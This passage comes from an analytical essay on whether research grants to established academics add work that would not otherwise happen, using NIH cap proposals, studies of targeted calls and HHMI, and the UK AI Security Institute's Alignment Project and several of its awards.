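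According to Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?*, the NIH's proposed limit would have affected about 3 per cent of researchers and allowed about 900 new grants. Wahls puts the number of new grants at 1,600. Well-known scientists and universities objected strongly, and the NIH dropped the plan within about a month. It instead promised to support up to 2,000 more early-career and mid-career researchers over five years, without limiting anyone else's grants.

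Wahls thought that even the original plan would have achieved little, because it limited the number of grants and not the dollars. Only about one in five investigators with more than $1 million a year had more than three such grants, so the limit would not have affected the rest. He proposed a minimum of $200,000 and a maximum of $800,000 a year per funded investigator. In 2015, 5,038 investigators received more than that maximum, for a total of $8.39 billion. Cutting each of them to $800,000 would have freed $4.36 billion. Raising the smallest budgets to the minimum would have taken $0.14 billion of that, leaving $4.22 billion, enough to give about 10,500 more people $400,000 each.

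This calculation shows how much money a dollar limit could move, but not how much research would result. A reviewer of *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* also objected that Wahls included overheads, which vary widely between universities. A scientist at a university with high overheads would reach the limit with less money for research.

### The 2026 proposal

In June 2026 the NIH returned to the idea. NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) invited comments on a cap of two, three or four project grants held at the same time. The agency made these estimates, using the 2025 financial year for the share of PIs:

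| Cap | PIs above the cap | Money freed | Share of project-grant money | New grants it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

The last column counts grants, at about $675,000 each, not people. A cap of two would bring in 5,230 new investigators only if every grant went to someone who had none, and some would presumably go to investigators who already had one.

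Under the NIH's preferred scheme, PIs above the cap would give up one grant each time they renewed another, and could not take on a new grant until they had made room under the cap. The alternative would require all of them to comply within a year. In either case, the university could ask to transfer a grant to another researcher instead of ending it. The transfer would free no money for other applicants, and the original PI might still run the project in practice.

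The NIH argues that supporting more PIs would allow scientists to test more ideas, spread money across more regions and institutions, and help researchers in early and mid-career. It also suggests that PIs with very large teams may be unable to supervise them properly. The straight-line relationship in the British data is some evidence against this, at least for groups of up to about 30 people, though it concerns only the number of papers. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), which represents biomedical researchers, supports a cap of three grants per PI. According to Cobb (2026), in *FASEB Supports NIH Research Project Grant Cap with Key Safeguards*, it wants a grant with several PIs to count as a fraction of a grant for each PI, and it wants exceptions for people who run shared resources such as biobanks.

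Good Science Project shares the NIH's aims but objects that the studies behind the proposal show only correlation, and that papers and citations are poor measures of progress against disease. It suggests an experiment in which the NIH would randomly assign applications to two tracks, one of which would favour new investigators or those with only one grant. This would be a much better test than another curve of output against funding, because it would compare two ways of spending the same kind of money.

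The benefit of a cap is hard to estimate without such an experiment. It equals what the new recipients gain minus what the large laboratories lose, and a flattening curve suggests only that the loss is small. Many of the new grants would go to applicants who now just miss the cut-off. For R01 applicants like these, a grant added only about one paper in five years, and most of them already had some NIH funding. So the cap would probably do the most good if the grants went to people who would otherwise have to close their laboratories.

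The new proposal also has the problem that Wahls saw in the 2017 plan, because it counts grants regardless of their size. A PI with three $150,000 grants would exceed a cap of two, while a PI with two $1 million grants would not. Researchers could respond by applying for fewer, larger grants. If the simulation from the selective university is right, this might lead to fewer papers, but in better journals, which some funders would welcome. But the cap would then free less money than the NIH expects.

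The consultation closed on 3 August with nearly 3,300 responses. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* reports that 40 per cent opposed the proposal, 32 per cent had mixed views and 27 per cent supported it. Half of the supporters wanted a cap of two, while half of the opponents wanted no cap and a third of them preferred a limit of four. Across all three groups, about two-thirds of respondents named a cap of some size and about a fifth wanted none. Respondents chose to write in, so their views don't show what most researchers think.

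Around 750 responses suggested limiting dollars instead of the number of grants, and about 700 wanted grants with several PIs to count only partially. The NIH says it is considering the comments and will provide more information later. It has not said whether it will adopt a cap or when it will decide.

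## What can a grant to an established researcher change besides the number of papers?

A professor whose total output hardly changes with another grant might still use it to work on a different subject, take bigger risks or train more people. These gains are the best argument for funding established researchers. The evidence for them is thinner than that on the number of papers, and some of it is also subject to selection bias.

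### Flat output and a change of topic

Professors have limited time, so work on a new subject usually replaces other work. Let N be a researcher's total number of papers and s the share of them on the funder's topic, with the subscript 1 for what happens with the grant and 0 for what happens without it. Then

extra papers on the topic = (s₁ − s₀)N₀ + s₁(N₁ − N₀)

The first term is the number of papers that would otherwise have been on another topic. The second is the topic's share of any increase in total output.

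Suppose a professor would write 14.5 papers in five years without the grant and 0.85 more with it, as in the R01 estimates. If a fifth of the papers are on the funder's topic either way, the funder gets only 0.17 extra papers on that topic. If the grant raises the share to 35 per cent, the funder gets about 2.5 extra, nearly all of them because the professor shifts towards the topic, and the professor writes 1.6 fewer papers on everything else. Total output rises by 0.85 papers in both cases.

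Displacement also matters less to a funder that cares about the topic, because the money a refused applicant finds elsewhere will often be for a different subject. A grant for a neglected subject could therefore change a lot even if displacement is complete, though it would change little if the professor was about to take up the subject anyway.

### The price of changing direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. He used the NIH's targeted calls, which typically set aside $2–3 million each for a narrow topic such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. NIH staff told him they write these calls largely to fill gaps in what the agency funds, though Congress also asks for research on particular diseases.

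To measure the distance between a scientist's earlier work and a call, Myers used an algorithm that scores how similar two biomedical texts are:

weight of a topic in a text = λ × √(1/f)

similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in text A × weight in text B)

Here f is how common the topic is in the whole literature, and λ rises with the number of times the text mentions it. Two texts score highly if both often mention the same rare topics. A shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score if λ is the same. This is because two papers that discuss the same obscure virus probably have more in common than two papers that both discuss cells.

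Scientists who answer a call for proposals don't have to shift their research all the way to its topic, because they can propose something between that topic and their earlier work. For those who applied, Myers measured how far the proposal was from their previous papers. He used these distances to predict how far the scientists who didn't apply would have had to shift.

He then assumed that scientists apply when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. The benefit depends on the money available and on the likely number of rivals, since a larger pot attracts more applicants and so lowers each one's chance of winning. If distance puts people off much more strongly than money attracts them, moving them must be expensive. A simplified version of the calculation is

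value of applying = a × similarity + b × ln(expected funding)

with similarity measured in standard deviations. If a is 1.4 times b, a scientist needs about four times the expected funding (e^1.4 ≈ 4) to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work.

Myers found a fourfold increase. In a 2018 version of the paper, he put the increase at $1 million a year, for what he called a qualitatively small change.

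His example is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A fairly similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average next project would be a trial, also in rhesus monkeys, of a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV. The virologist would need four times the expected funding to choose the immunodeficiency virus project over the dengue one.

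Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a piece for a wider audience, estimates that changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent would cost roughly $4 million, much more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants. Equipment accounts for some of this, since single items in a biomedical laboratory routinely cost over $100,000. Scientists who change direction also lose some of the advantage of years of specialised knowledge. If they moved into a theoretical field, they wouldn't need to buy the equipment, but they would still have to learn the field.

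The raw data support the same conclusion. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a funding call has about 100 times as much effect on whether a researcher applies as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less.

Many scientists must be moving for less than the $4 million, since Myers says that changes of 30 per cent are common in his data. Presumably they already wanted to move. But a grant changes a researcher's direction least if they were about to enter the field anyway. A call with a modest budget will mostly attract such people, and their enthusiasm for the subject is poor evidence that they needed the money to work on it.

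Scientists in the model respond to expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A $1 million grant with a 20 per cent chance of success has an expected value of $200,000. A funder could raise this to $800,000 by offering $4 million at the same odds, or $1 million with an 80 per cent chance. If scientists weigh money and odds this way, a funder might spend less to change their research direction by approaching a few of them directly than by holding a large competition.

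It may also take less money to draw researchers to a more attractive topic. When Thomas Insel directed the National Institute of Mental Health, he justified targeted calls as a way to open up neglected fields and support risky science that ordinary reviewers might reject. Scientists may avoid some of these topics because they seem unpromising or hard to publish on, as well as unfamiliar.

Myers also compared scientists who won targeted grants with those who applied and lost. NIH reviewers score proposals by scientific area, but each institute pays for grants from its own budget, so one institute can fund a proposal while another rejects an equally good one. Using these differences, Myers found that winners published more than losers and that the winners' papers were closer to the subject of the call. This is the best evidence that a grant can change what a scientist works on. But both effects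 faded after four to five years, so the grants seem to have led to a few years of work on the topic but no lasting change in what the winners studied.

The work may also be less influential than a scientist's usual research. Papers further from their authors' earlier work tend to have less impact, and this was true even when the COVID-19 pandemic drew many researchers to an urgent new subject.

In the published paper, Myers concludes that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset by the more productive scientists it attracts. This possible offset is a good reason for the NIH to keep using targeted calls, but it isn't evidence of additionality, because it comes largely from who applies.

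### Ordinary R01s and the funder's journals

Jacob and Lefgren also looked for changes in research direction among R01 applicants, excluding those who had responded to targeted calls. As with the F32 fellows, they used the journals applicants published in to judge their topics. On average, each journal in which rejected applicants published carried 0.96 per cent of the institute's papers.

Winners scored 0.194 points higher than losers. Controlling for the review score, personal details and earlier work, including the journals the researcher had already published in, cut the difference to 0.078. Recorded differences that predated the grant therefore accounted for about 60 per cent of the original gap. The remaining gap is a shift of about 8 per cent towards the institute's favoured journals, clearly distinguishable from zero (the standard error is 0.011). Researchers aged 45 or over shifted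 about as much as younger ones.

By contrast, the stricter cut-off method gives an estimate of −0.06, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true effect could be anything from a 23 per cent shift away from the institute's journals to a 10 per cent shift towards them. Jacob and Lefgren ran nine versions of the analysis. All nine estimates were negative, and none was statistically significant.

The claim that an R01 moves established researchers towards the funder's field therefore rests on correlation. In one respect, comparing winners and losers near the cut-off is more trustworthy here than it was for total output, because the two groups had been publishing in similar journals before they applied, even though the winners had weaker publication records.

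At the heart, lung and blood institute, though, the most popular journal is the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, which carries 4.9 per cent of grant-holders' articles and covers all of biochemistry. A scientist could move from liver disease to heart disease and keep publishing there, and this measure would miss the change. R01 applicants also choose their own subjects, so there was less reason to expect a change of subject than with targeted calls.

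### Money for riskier research

Some research is worth funding even though most attempts at it will fail. A professor with a permanent post can survive a failed project better than a postdoc, but may still avoid projects that are likely to fail if the next grant depends on steady results.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied a programme meant to remove this pressure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, supports leading biomedical scientists in their own universities. It chooses people instead of projects and lets them change direction without asking permission. During the study period, appointments lasted five years, the first review was fairly lenient, and anyone who lost the appointment received reduced support for another two years. An R01 pays for a stated project. At the National Cancer Institute in 2000, R01s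 lasted an average of 3.1 years, which left little time to recover from a bad idea before applying for renewal.

The study followed 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and, for comparison, nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their field and record, and gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled HHMI's choices. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

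By this method, HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. It also led to 35 per cent more "flops", papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper, after adjusting for age. The investigators' papers also used newer keywords, and their keywords changed more after the appointment.

These results would be hard to explain as the effect of one more ordinary grant. But the flops are weaker evidence against selection than Azoulay and colleagues suggest. They argue that a committee that had simply picked rising stars should have ended up with fewer failures. The HHMI investigators published 39 per cent more papers and 35 per cent more flops, so the proportion of flops stayed about the same (1.35 ÷ 1.39 = 0.97), while the proportion of papers in the top 1 per cent rose by about two-fifths (1.96 ÷ 1.39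 = 1.41). These ratios are only approximate, because the estimates come from separate regressions. One would also expect more hits with no higher rate of flops if the committee was good at spotting people about to do their best work. The change in keywords is better evidence that the scientists were trying new things.

A critic on Nintil, a blog about science and technology, calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. He adds that Azoulay is unsure how far the model could expand. HHMI gives its investigators prestige and generous funding as well as freedom, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered.

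A fourth R01 gives a professor very little of that freedom. It comes with its own aims, reports and renewal date, so it may leave less time for speculative work. But several grants with different end dates protect a laboratory if one project fails, and a professor might use that security to try a riskier project. The HHMI study provides no evidence on which effect is larger.

Longer grants alone would probably not reproduce the HHMI results. In a survey that offered academics hypothetical grants, longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effect was small. Researchers were also very unwilling to accept less money in return for a longer grant.

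*Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) also suggests that a grant's effect depends on the researcher's status. It compared Japanese papers supported by competitive project grants with papers supported by universities' core budgets. The competitively funded papers were more novel on average, but only among higher-status researchers, such as those who were senior or male. Among junior and female researchers, the competitively funded papers were less novel. Wang, Lee and Walsh think the likely reason is that selection panels are less receptive to unusual ideas from people with little standing.

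This somewhat supports funding established researchers for risky work, since they seem better able to get panels to approve it. But the comparison is between two kinds of funding, and it doesn't show that another grant makes anyone more adventurous. Original researchers may also be more likely to reach senior posts. And if panels do reject novel ideas from junior applicants, a funder could judge those ideas more fairly, which might produce more novel work than giving a professor another grant.

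### Students and staff on a professor's grant

Money awarded to a professor often pays other people's salaries. In the average NIH-funded laboratory studied by Sattari and colleagues, 68 per cent of direct spending went on employees. When a laboratory's funding rose by $100,000, about three-quarters of the additional direct spending went on employees.

Early-career researchers benefited less than one might expect. Employment rose most among research staff and faculty, including faculty other than the PI, so larger laboratories have relatively more of both. People aged 45 to 54 saw the largest percentage increase of any age group. Undergraduate jobs also grew quickly in percentage terms, but from a very low base.

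The effect on publications was more widely spread. Another $100,000 was associated with about 0.25 more papers a year by faculty, only 1.2 per cent of their average. Graduate students and staff published 3 to 4 per cent more, which for all of a laboratory's graduate students together was less than a tenth of a paper a year. These estimates are noisy. Papers by postdocs also seemed to rise in the year before the money arrived, perhaps because PIs hired people in anticipation or because the NIH was funding laboratories that were already improving.

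Many of the papers by people on a grant appear after they have left the laboratory:

| Role in the laboratory | Share of papers published after the last payment from the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Faculty | 32.5% |
| Postdocs | 52.7% |
| Graduate students | 60.2% |
| Undergraduates | 65.0% |

A study that stops when the grant ends will miss more of the trainees' work than of the professor's. But the table shows when the papers appeared, not whether the grant led to them. A student who spent one summer in a laboratory might have had the same career without that summer.

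The total effect depends heavily on which papers one counts. Sattari and colleagues' estimate of 0.8 more papers per $100,000 falls to about 0.12 when counting only papers that acknowledge the PI's grants. The smaller figure leaves out later work by people trained on the grant. The larger one may be too high, because a laboratory that uses the money to hire a productive postdoc gets credit for papers the postdoc would have written elsewhere. Controlling for the number of employees hardly changed the estimate, but richer laboratories may still hire better people.

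A grant's effect depends as much on what trainees would have done without it as on what the professor would have done. A student whom one professor can't afford may join another professor's group, and the grant then changes only where the student trains. In the funding gaps that Tham and colleagues studied, trainees seem to have lacked this alternative mainly when their laboratory had a single R01. Protecting trainees is therefore a much stronger reason to fund a professor who is about to lose their only grant than one who has three grants and is applying for a fourth.

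Sattari and colleagues did not track trainees' later jobs. They suggest that students from well-funded laboratories might be more likely to become faculty, while students from less well-funded ones might get discouraged and leave, but they doubt this is the main reason for the gain in papers.

For a funder with a narrow purpose, training students may be the most valuable thing a professor's grant can buy. Students have little earlier work to abandon, so moving them to a new subject should cost the funder much less than moving their supervisor, and they may stay with it after the supervisor returns to other work. This is a guess, because Myers studied scientists applying for their own grants, not the students who worked for them.

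### What publication studies would detect

Studies of total output can't show whether a grant changed a researcher's topic. A funder can check this by comparing the text of researchers' papers before and after the award, as Myers did, but it also needs to make the same comparison for similar applicants who were refused.

Publication studies partly capture riskier research, since its successes raise citation counts. They capture it poorly if they stop counting citations after a few years or cap the highest counts. Projects that fail without producing a paper don't appear in these studies, so a low share of rarely cited papers doesn't show that a researcher has avoided risk.

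A professor's total includes trainees' papers only when the professor is a co-author. Studies that follow everyone on the payroll find many more of the trainees' papers, but they still miss people who leave research for teaching or industry, where their training may be just as useful.

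## Who can apply for alignment grants, and who has won them?

An additional grant to a professor seems most likely to have an effect when the funder chooses the topic, or when the money pays for students and staff. Whether alignment grants have this effect depends on what funders will pay for and whom they pick. Several funders have run alignment calls open to established academics. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has requested proposals on technical AI safety, the NSF has had a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the charity Schmidt Sciences has AI safety programmes, and OpenAI has offered Superalignment Fast Grants.

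The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs another such call, the Alignment Project, which OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences help to fund. AISI has explained in detail who may lead a project and what the money may pay for.

### Sixty winners from more than 800 applications

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million and took applications until 10 September. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, with larger grants possible. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is less than 7.5 per cent of all applications but 59 per cent of the shortlist. The funded projects came from only eight countries.

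By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That would be £450,000 each if 60 projects shared it equally, but they may not have received all of it. The UK government's press release about the awards, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, announced £27 million for alignment research and a second round in the summer, so some of the money may have been meant for later projects. UK AISI now says on the fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*, that it awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round. It also says that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other grants to academics.

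It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes computing. When the fund launched, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that backs it, listed up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits as an extra benefit.

If the average grant was £450,000, the expected funding per application, which is what counts in Myers's model, was about £34,000 (7.5 per cent of £450,000). But applicants couldn't have worked this out, because the fund had no earlier rounds from which to judge the odds.

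### Who may lead a project

Researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and companies in any country could apply. A university qualified if its country's main research funder would support it. AISI set no limits on age or years since the PhD and reserved no money for early-career researchers.

Some of the rules are nonetheless easier for a professor to meet. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI's answers to applicants, states that the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. Most PhD students therefore can't lead a project, although they can work on one. Read literally, the rule also prevents a postdoc from leading a project that would outlast their contract. The funding agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. This is probably a bigger obstacle for junior researchers,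 who move more often than tenured professors.

Independent researchers could apply too, and AISI offered to match them with an organisation that would manage the grant.

Applicants whom AISI had turned down elsewhere got another chance. It encouraged people who had failed to win money from two of its earlier schemes to bring the same projects to the Alignment Project. One of these was the Challenge Fund, which covers AI safety and security more broadly. The terms of the two funds, the second of which AISI describes in UK AISI's *Grants*, compare as follows:

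| | Alignment Project | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 30 July 2025 | 5 March 2025 |
| Grant size | £50,000 to £1 million, possibly more | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Eligible organisations | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | Universities and non-profits in any country |
| Subject | Alignment and control of AI systems | AI safety and security, including misuse and cyber-attacks |
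| What applicants must show about their need for the money | Why their organisation needs financial help to do the research | That the research "would not otherwise occur without this funding" |

The last row shows the closest either fund comes to asking about additionality. The Challenge Fund's wording almost defines it, but AISI does not explain how it checks the claim, and applicants have a strong incentive to make it. The Alignment Project only asked applicants to explain why they needed AISI's help, within the 200 words they had to outline and justify their budget. A professor could truthfully answer that the university has no money for the project without mentioning that another funder might.

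AISI judged proposals by five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether the results would be useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver. None concerns what the applicant would do without the grant. The first-stage form also had no question about the applicant's other grants, though applicants had to declare any other funding for the same project.

### What the money may pay for

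The fund covers all eligible costs, including salaries, materials, software, computing, travel and overheads that directly support the project. It will pay for postdocs and PhD students as well as the lead researcher's own time, and AISI told applicants that it had no preference between funding students and postdocs and funding the lead researcher. The choice matters because a university may already be paying the lead researcher's salary.

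A grant can support a PhD student only while the student works on the project, and AISI does not intend it to cover a full four-year PhD. Even with a two-year project, the supervisor would have to find money for the other two years. The fund also does not pay for equipment that would mainly be useful after the project ends.

AISI also won't pay for training, because it expects teams to have the skills they need already. This rule seems inconsistent with AISI's wish to attract people from outside alignment, who have to learn a new field. Applicants might get round it by charging for the hours they spend reading about the subject. Each shortlisted applicant did get help from a research sponsor on AISI's staff, who worked with them for three or four weeks to improve the proposal. Sponsors typically hold monthly calls with the winners.

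The timetable favours people who already have a team. AISI planned to tell winners in November 2025 and wanted them to start work within about two weeks of signing the agreement. It recommended that projects last between six months and two years, but only four to six months if AISI itself was paying. Hiring a postdoc can easily take that long. When applicants raised this at an online briefing, AISI replied that they could include recruitment time in their plans, and that new faculty who were still hiring could ask for a later start.

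AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, so the host has to cover the costs first. A large university can do this without much trouble, but a small non-profit might struggle.

### Newcomers to alignment, but not to research

UK AISI wanted applicants from other fields. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomes people who are "just beginning to explore" alignment, and says that solving the problem will take experts who may never have considered it. AISI also chose its topics with these applicants in mind, from information theory to economics and cognitive science. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that AISI deliberately focused on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. If AISI is right, fewer other funders would have paid for the same work.

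The fund was less open to people with little research experience. Applicants had to list their team's five most relevant earlier papers, patents or other products, and the fifth criterion covers track record. When asked at the briefing whether people changing careers could apply without much research experience, AISI said it would judge each case separately, but that approval was less likely without evidence of having successfully delivered work "in the field".

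"The field" here could mean alignment or the applicant's own discipline. If it means alignment, the rule favours people who would probably have kept working on alignment anyway. If it means the applicant's own discipline, an economist or physicist with a long record could qualify without having written about AI. The awards suggest that AISI at least sometimes accepted a record in another discipline.

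### Six of the sixty awards

AISI has published the names of all the winners, but the names alone don't show their career stages or other funding. For six of the projects, announcements by AISI or the winners' institutes give enough detail to try to classify the winners.

A lead researcher counts as established if they are listed in the announcement with a named professorship, and as a new group leader if they joined their institute to lead a group less than three years before the award. Earlier work on alignment or AI safety counts only if the announcement describes it. Everything else counts as "not stated", even where a quick search would probably find the answer.

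| Project | Lead researchers | Career stage | Earlier alignment or safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and incentives for controlling AI | Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | Established | Not stated |
| Making the training of AI models more predictable | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI models that can tell when someone is testing them | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) | New group leaders | Yes |
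| Correcting bad behaviour that models learn while in use | Linglong Kong (Amii, Canada) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Measuring rare failures of language models | Bei Jiang (Amii, Canada) | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Scientist AI", a system meant to be safe by design | None named (LawZero, a non-profit) | Not applicable | Yes, by the organisation |

Of the nine named lead researchers, two are established, three are new group leaders and four are unclassified. Three had worked on AI safety before, and the announcements don't make clear whether the other six had. None of the announcements lists a lead researcher's other current grants.

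These proportions shouldn't be applied to the other 54 projects, because AISI chose three of the six to illustrate the range of what it funds, and the other three are here because two institutes publicised them. The sample does show that the fund supports both eminent professors and people who recently started a research group.

Bergemann and Morris look like the outsiders AISI hoped to attract. Both are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, and AISI describes them as bringing tools from that work to alignment. The Stanford project also draws on work from outside alignment. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, had already developed a new method for training models, and the grant pays to test it at a larger scale and find out whether it can steer models towards safer behaviour.

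The German award went to people who were already in the field. According to ELLIS Institute (2026), the grant will support five researchers working full time for two years. That two-year term is much longer than the four to six months AISI had recommended for projects it paid for itself, even though this grant is funded by AISI's parent department. Andriushchenko joined the institute in September 2025, the month of the application deadline, and Abdelnabi followed in October, so both were building new groups when the money arrived. Geiping had been there since 2023 and leads a large team. "New group leader" therefore covers people in different positions. Any of the three may also have led researchers elsewhere.

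The Canadian grants are much smaller. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reports that Kong and Jiang will each receive $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars (roughly £90,000). They also get computing resources and may be able to extend the grant for a second year. Two researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto won money through the same Canadian partner, and all four hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Positions like these usually come with research money, so all four probably had other funding, but Amii doesn't say how much the chairs provide. Junior and senior faculty can both hold such posts, so the chairs don't show what career stage the four are at.

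Extending all four grants for a second year may be hard to afford. If the Toronto grants are the same size as Amii's, the four cost $660,000 for the first year and would cost $1.32 million over two. CIFAR had announced a Canadian contribution of up to $1 million.

LawZero is harder to classify, because the grant went to an organisation and AISI names only its founder, Yoshua Bengio, a full professor at the Université de Montréal. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, but a separate panel and selection board decide on applications, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when assessing them. An organisation founded by one of the fund's advisers probably had plenty of contacts with other funders.

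Someone classifying all 60 projects could find most lead researchers' career stage from their CVs, and their earlier alignment work from their papers. Their other funding would be hardest to find. Government agencies often publish their grants, but universities' internal budgets and gifts from companies are much less visible. AISI has some of this information because applicants had to declare co-funding, but that covers only money for the proposed project, so a professor would not have had to declare large grants for other work.

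## How additional are alignment grants to established academics likely to be?

AISI has announced who won its alignment grants, but we can't learn from that what the winners would have done if AISI had refused them. No alignment funder appears to have measured this for academics. We therefore have to infer an answer from studies of other grants and from what limits AI research at universities.

For an alignment funder, the gain that matters is the extra alignment work, not the extra papers in total. A refused applicant might find other money for the same project, or might do some of the work with no new money at all. Let a₁ be the number of alignment papers the researcher writes with the grant, a₀ the number with neither the grant nor a replacement, and p the chance of finding a replacement that pays for the same work. If the replacement is as good as the grant, then

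additional alignment papers = (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)

So p depends on the researcher's other funding, and a₀ depends mostly on what they were already planning to do. Career stage matters only through its effect on these numbers.

### Three invented applicants

Suppose three researchers each apply for $500,000 over four years. All the numbers here are invented.

The alignment professor already has several grants. She would write 14 alignment papers with the new grant and 12 without it, and six papers on other subjects either way. She has a 50 per cent chance of getting the money elsewhere.

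The machine learning professor is equally well funded, but he works on making image recognition faster and has never written about alignment. With the grant, he would move two students to alignment and write four papers on it with them. Nobody else would pay him to change subject, so without the grant the same students would write four more papers on image recognition.

The new PI has no grant. She would write five alignment papers with the money and one without it, and has a 25 per cent chance of finding replacement funding. She would write three papers on other topics either way.

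| Applicant | Alignment papers with the grant | Average without the grant | Additional alignment papers | Change in total papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment professor | 14 | 13 | 1 | +1 |
| Machine learning professor | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| New PI | 5 | 2 | 3 | +3 |

The new PI's average without the grant is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.

In a study of total output, the machine learning professor would appear to have gained nothing, even though his grant adds the most alignment work. Reports from the winners would also be misleading, because the alignment professor might list six papers that acknowledge the grant, more than either of the others could, even though the grant added only one.

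Different assumptions about funding and plans would completely change the order. If the alignment professor's other grants were about to end, she might write only four alignment papers without the new grant and have a 20 per cent chance of replacing it. The grant would then add 0.8 × (14 − 4) = 8 papers. If the machine learning professor had already decided to move into alignment and would write three papers on it anyway, his grant would add one paper. If the new PI's university had promised her a generous start-up package, p might be 0.9, and her grant would add 0.4 papers.

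An established professor can therefore be the best or the worst person to fund. To judge which, a funder would find applicants' current grants and recent papers much more useful than their ages.

The table counts every alignment paper equally, which probably overstates the value of the machine learning professor's grant. Scientists tend to have less impact when they publish far from their earlier work. If his alignment papers were worth half as much as the others', his grant would add the equivalent of two papers, less than the new PI's would. He would also write four fewer papers on image recognition, a loss that may not matter to an alignment funder but presumably matters to someone else.

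A grant can also make research happen sooner. If a rejected applicant finds funding a year later and does the same project, a count of papers after ten years will show no additionality. For research on AI systems that may be obsolete in a year, that delay could matter more than in most fields.

### How far the grant studies carry over

The R01 study suggests that an established researcher who receives one more grant publishes about one more paper over five years. That figure may not apply to alignment professors, because the study covers different people in a different market for funding.

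Between 82 and 85 per cent of the applicants Jacob and Lefgren studied, including the postdoctoral fellows, came from the biological sciences, and only 6 to 9 per cent from physical science departments. Their simpler regressions show a larger effect of the R01 on biological scientists than on physical or social scientists, perhaps because laboratory work needs expensive equipment. If computer scientists resemble physicists, an alignment grant might add even less to total output than an R01. But in Switzerland, Heyard and Hottenrott found a larger gain in the physical sciences and engineering than in the life sciences. These results conflict, so they give no reason to adjust the R01 figure up or down for computer science.

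The applications also date from 1980 to 2000. Machine learning researchers now publish mainly in conference proceedings and preprints, often within months of starting a project. This makes the effect of a short grant easier to see, but another team may finish a refused applicant's project before the applicant finds other funding.

A more important limitation is that the R01 study left out targeted calls. Some applicants to an alignment call will already be working on its subject and others will not, and the R01 estimate does not distinguish between these groups.

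Alignment researchers may also find it harder to replace a lost grant. Jacob and Lefgren expect this for subjects that other funders ignore, and alignment seems closer to that than most of biomedicine does. It has fewer funders, and many of them have joined the same fund, the Alignment Project, whose partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. UK AISI says each funder may review and score the applications by its own criteria. An applicant whom the Alignment Project rejects may therefore have lost the support of several possible funders at once, although any of them could still fund the work through another scheme.

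Applicants can find other funding more easily if they can present their work as something other than alignment. A project on detecting when a language model is wrong might qualify for a general machine learning grant or a gift from a company that wants more reliable products. A project on whether a model would hide its intentions from its developers has fewer alternative sources of funding. Two alignment proposals of equal quality can therefore have very different values of p.

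An estimate at AISI's cut-off would also apply only to the lowest-ranked few of its 60 winners and the best of the 41 finalists it didn't fund. A grant might lead to more good work from the top-ranked applicants, but they are also the people other funders would most like to support.

Myers's study is a closer parallel. It found that targeted calls moved winners towards the funder's subject for a few years, but the scientists it covered worked in biomedicine, where a new subject can require a new laboratory. A machine learning professor who moves into alignment can often keep the same models, code and computers, so the move should cost less than the roughly $4 million that Myers estimated for a 30 per cent change. This makes it more plausible that a grant of £450,000 could change a professor's direction. But if the move is cheap, a professor who wants to make it may not need a grant.

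### What limits AI research at universities

A grant leads to additional research only if it provides something the researcher is short of. For an academic AI group, this could be money in general, computing power, staff or the professor's time.

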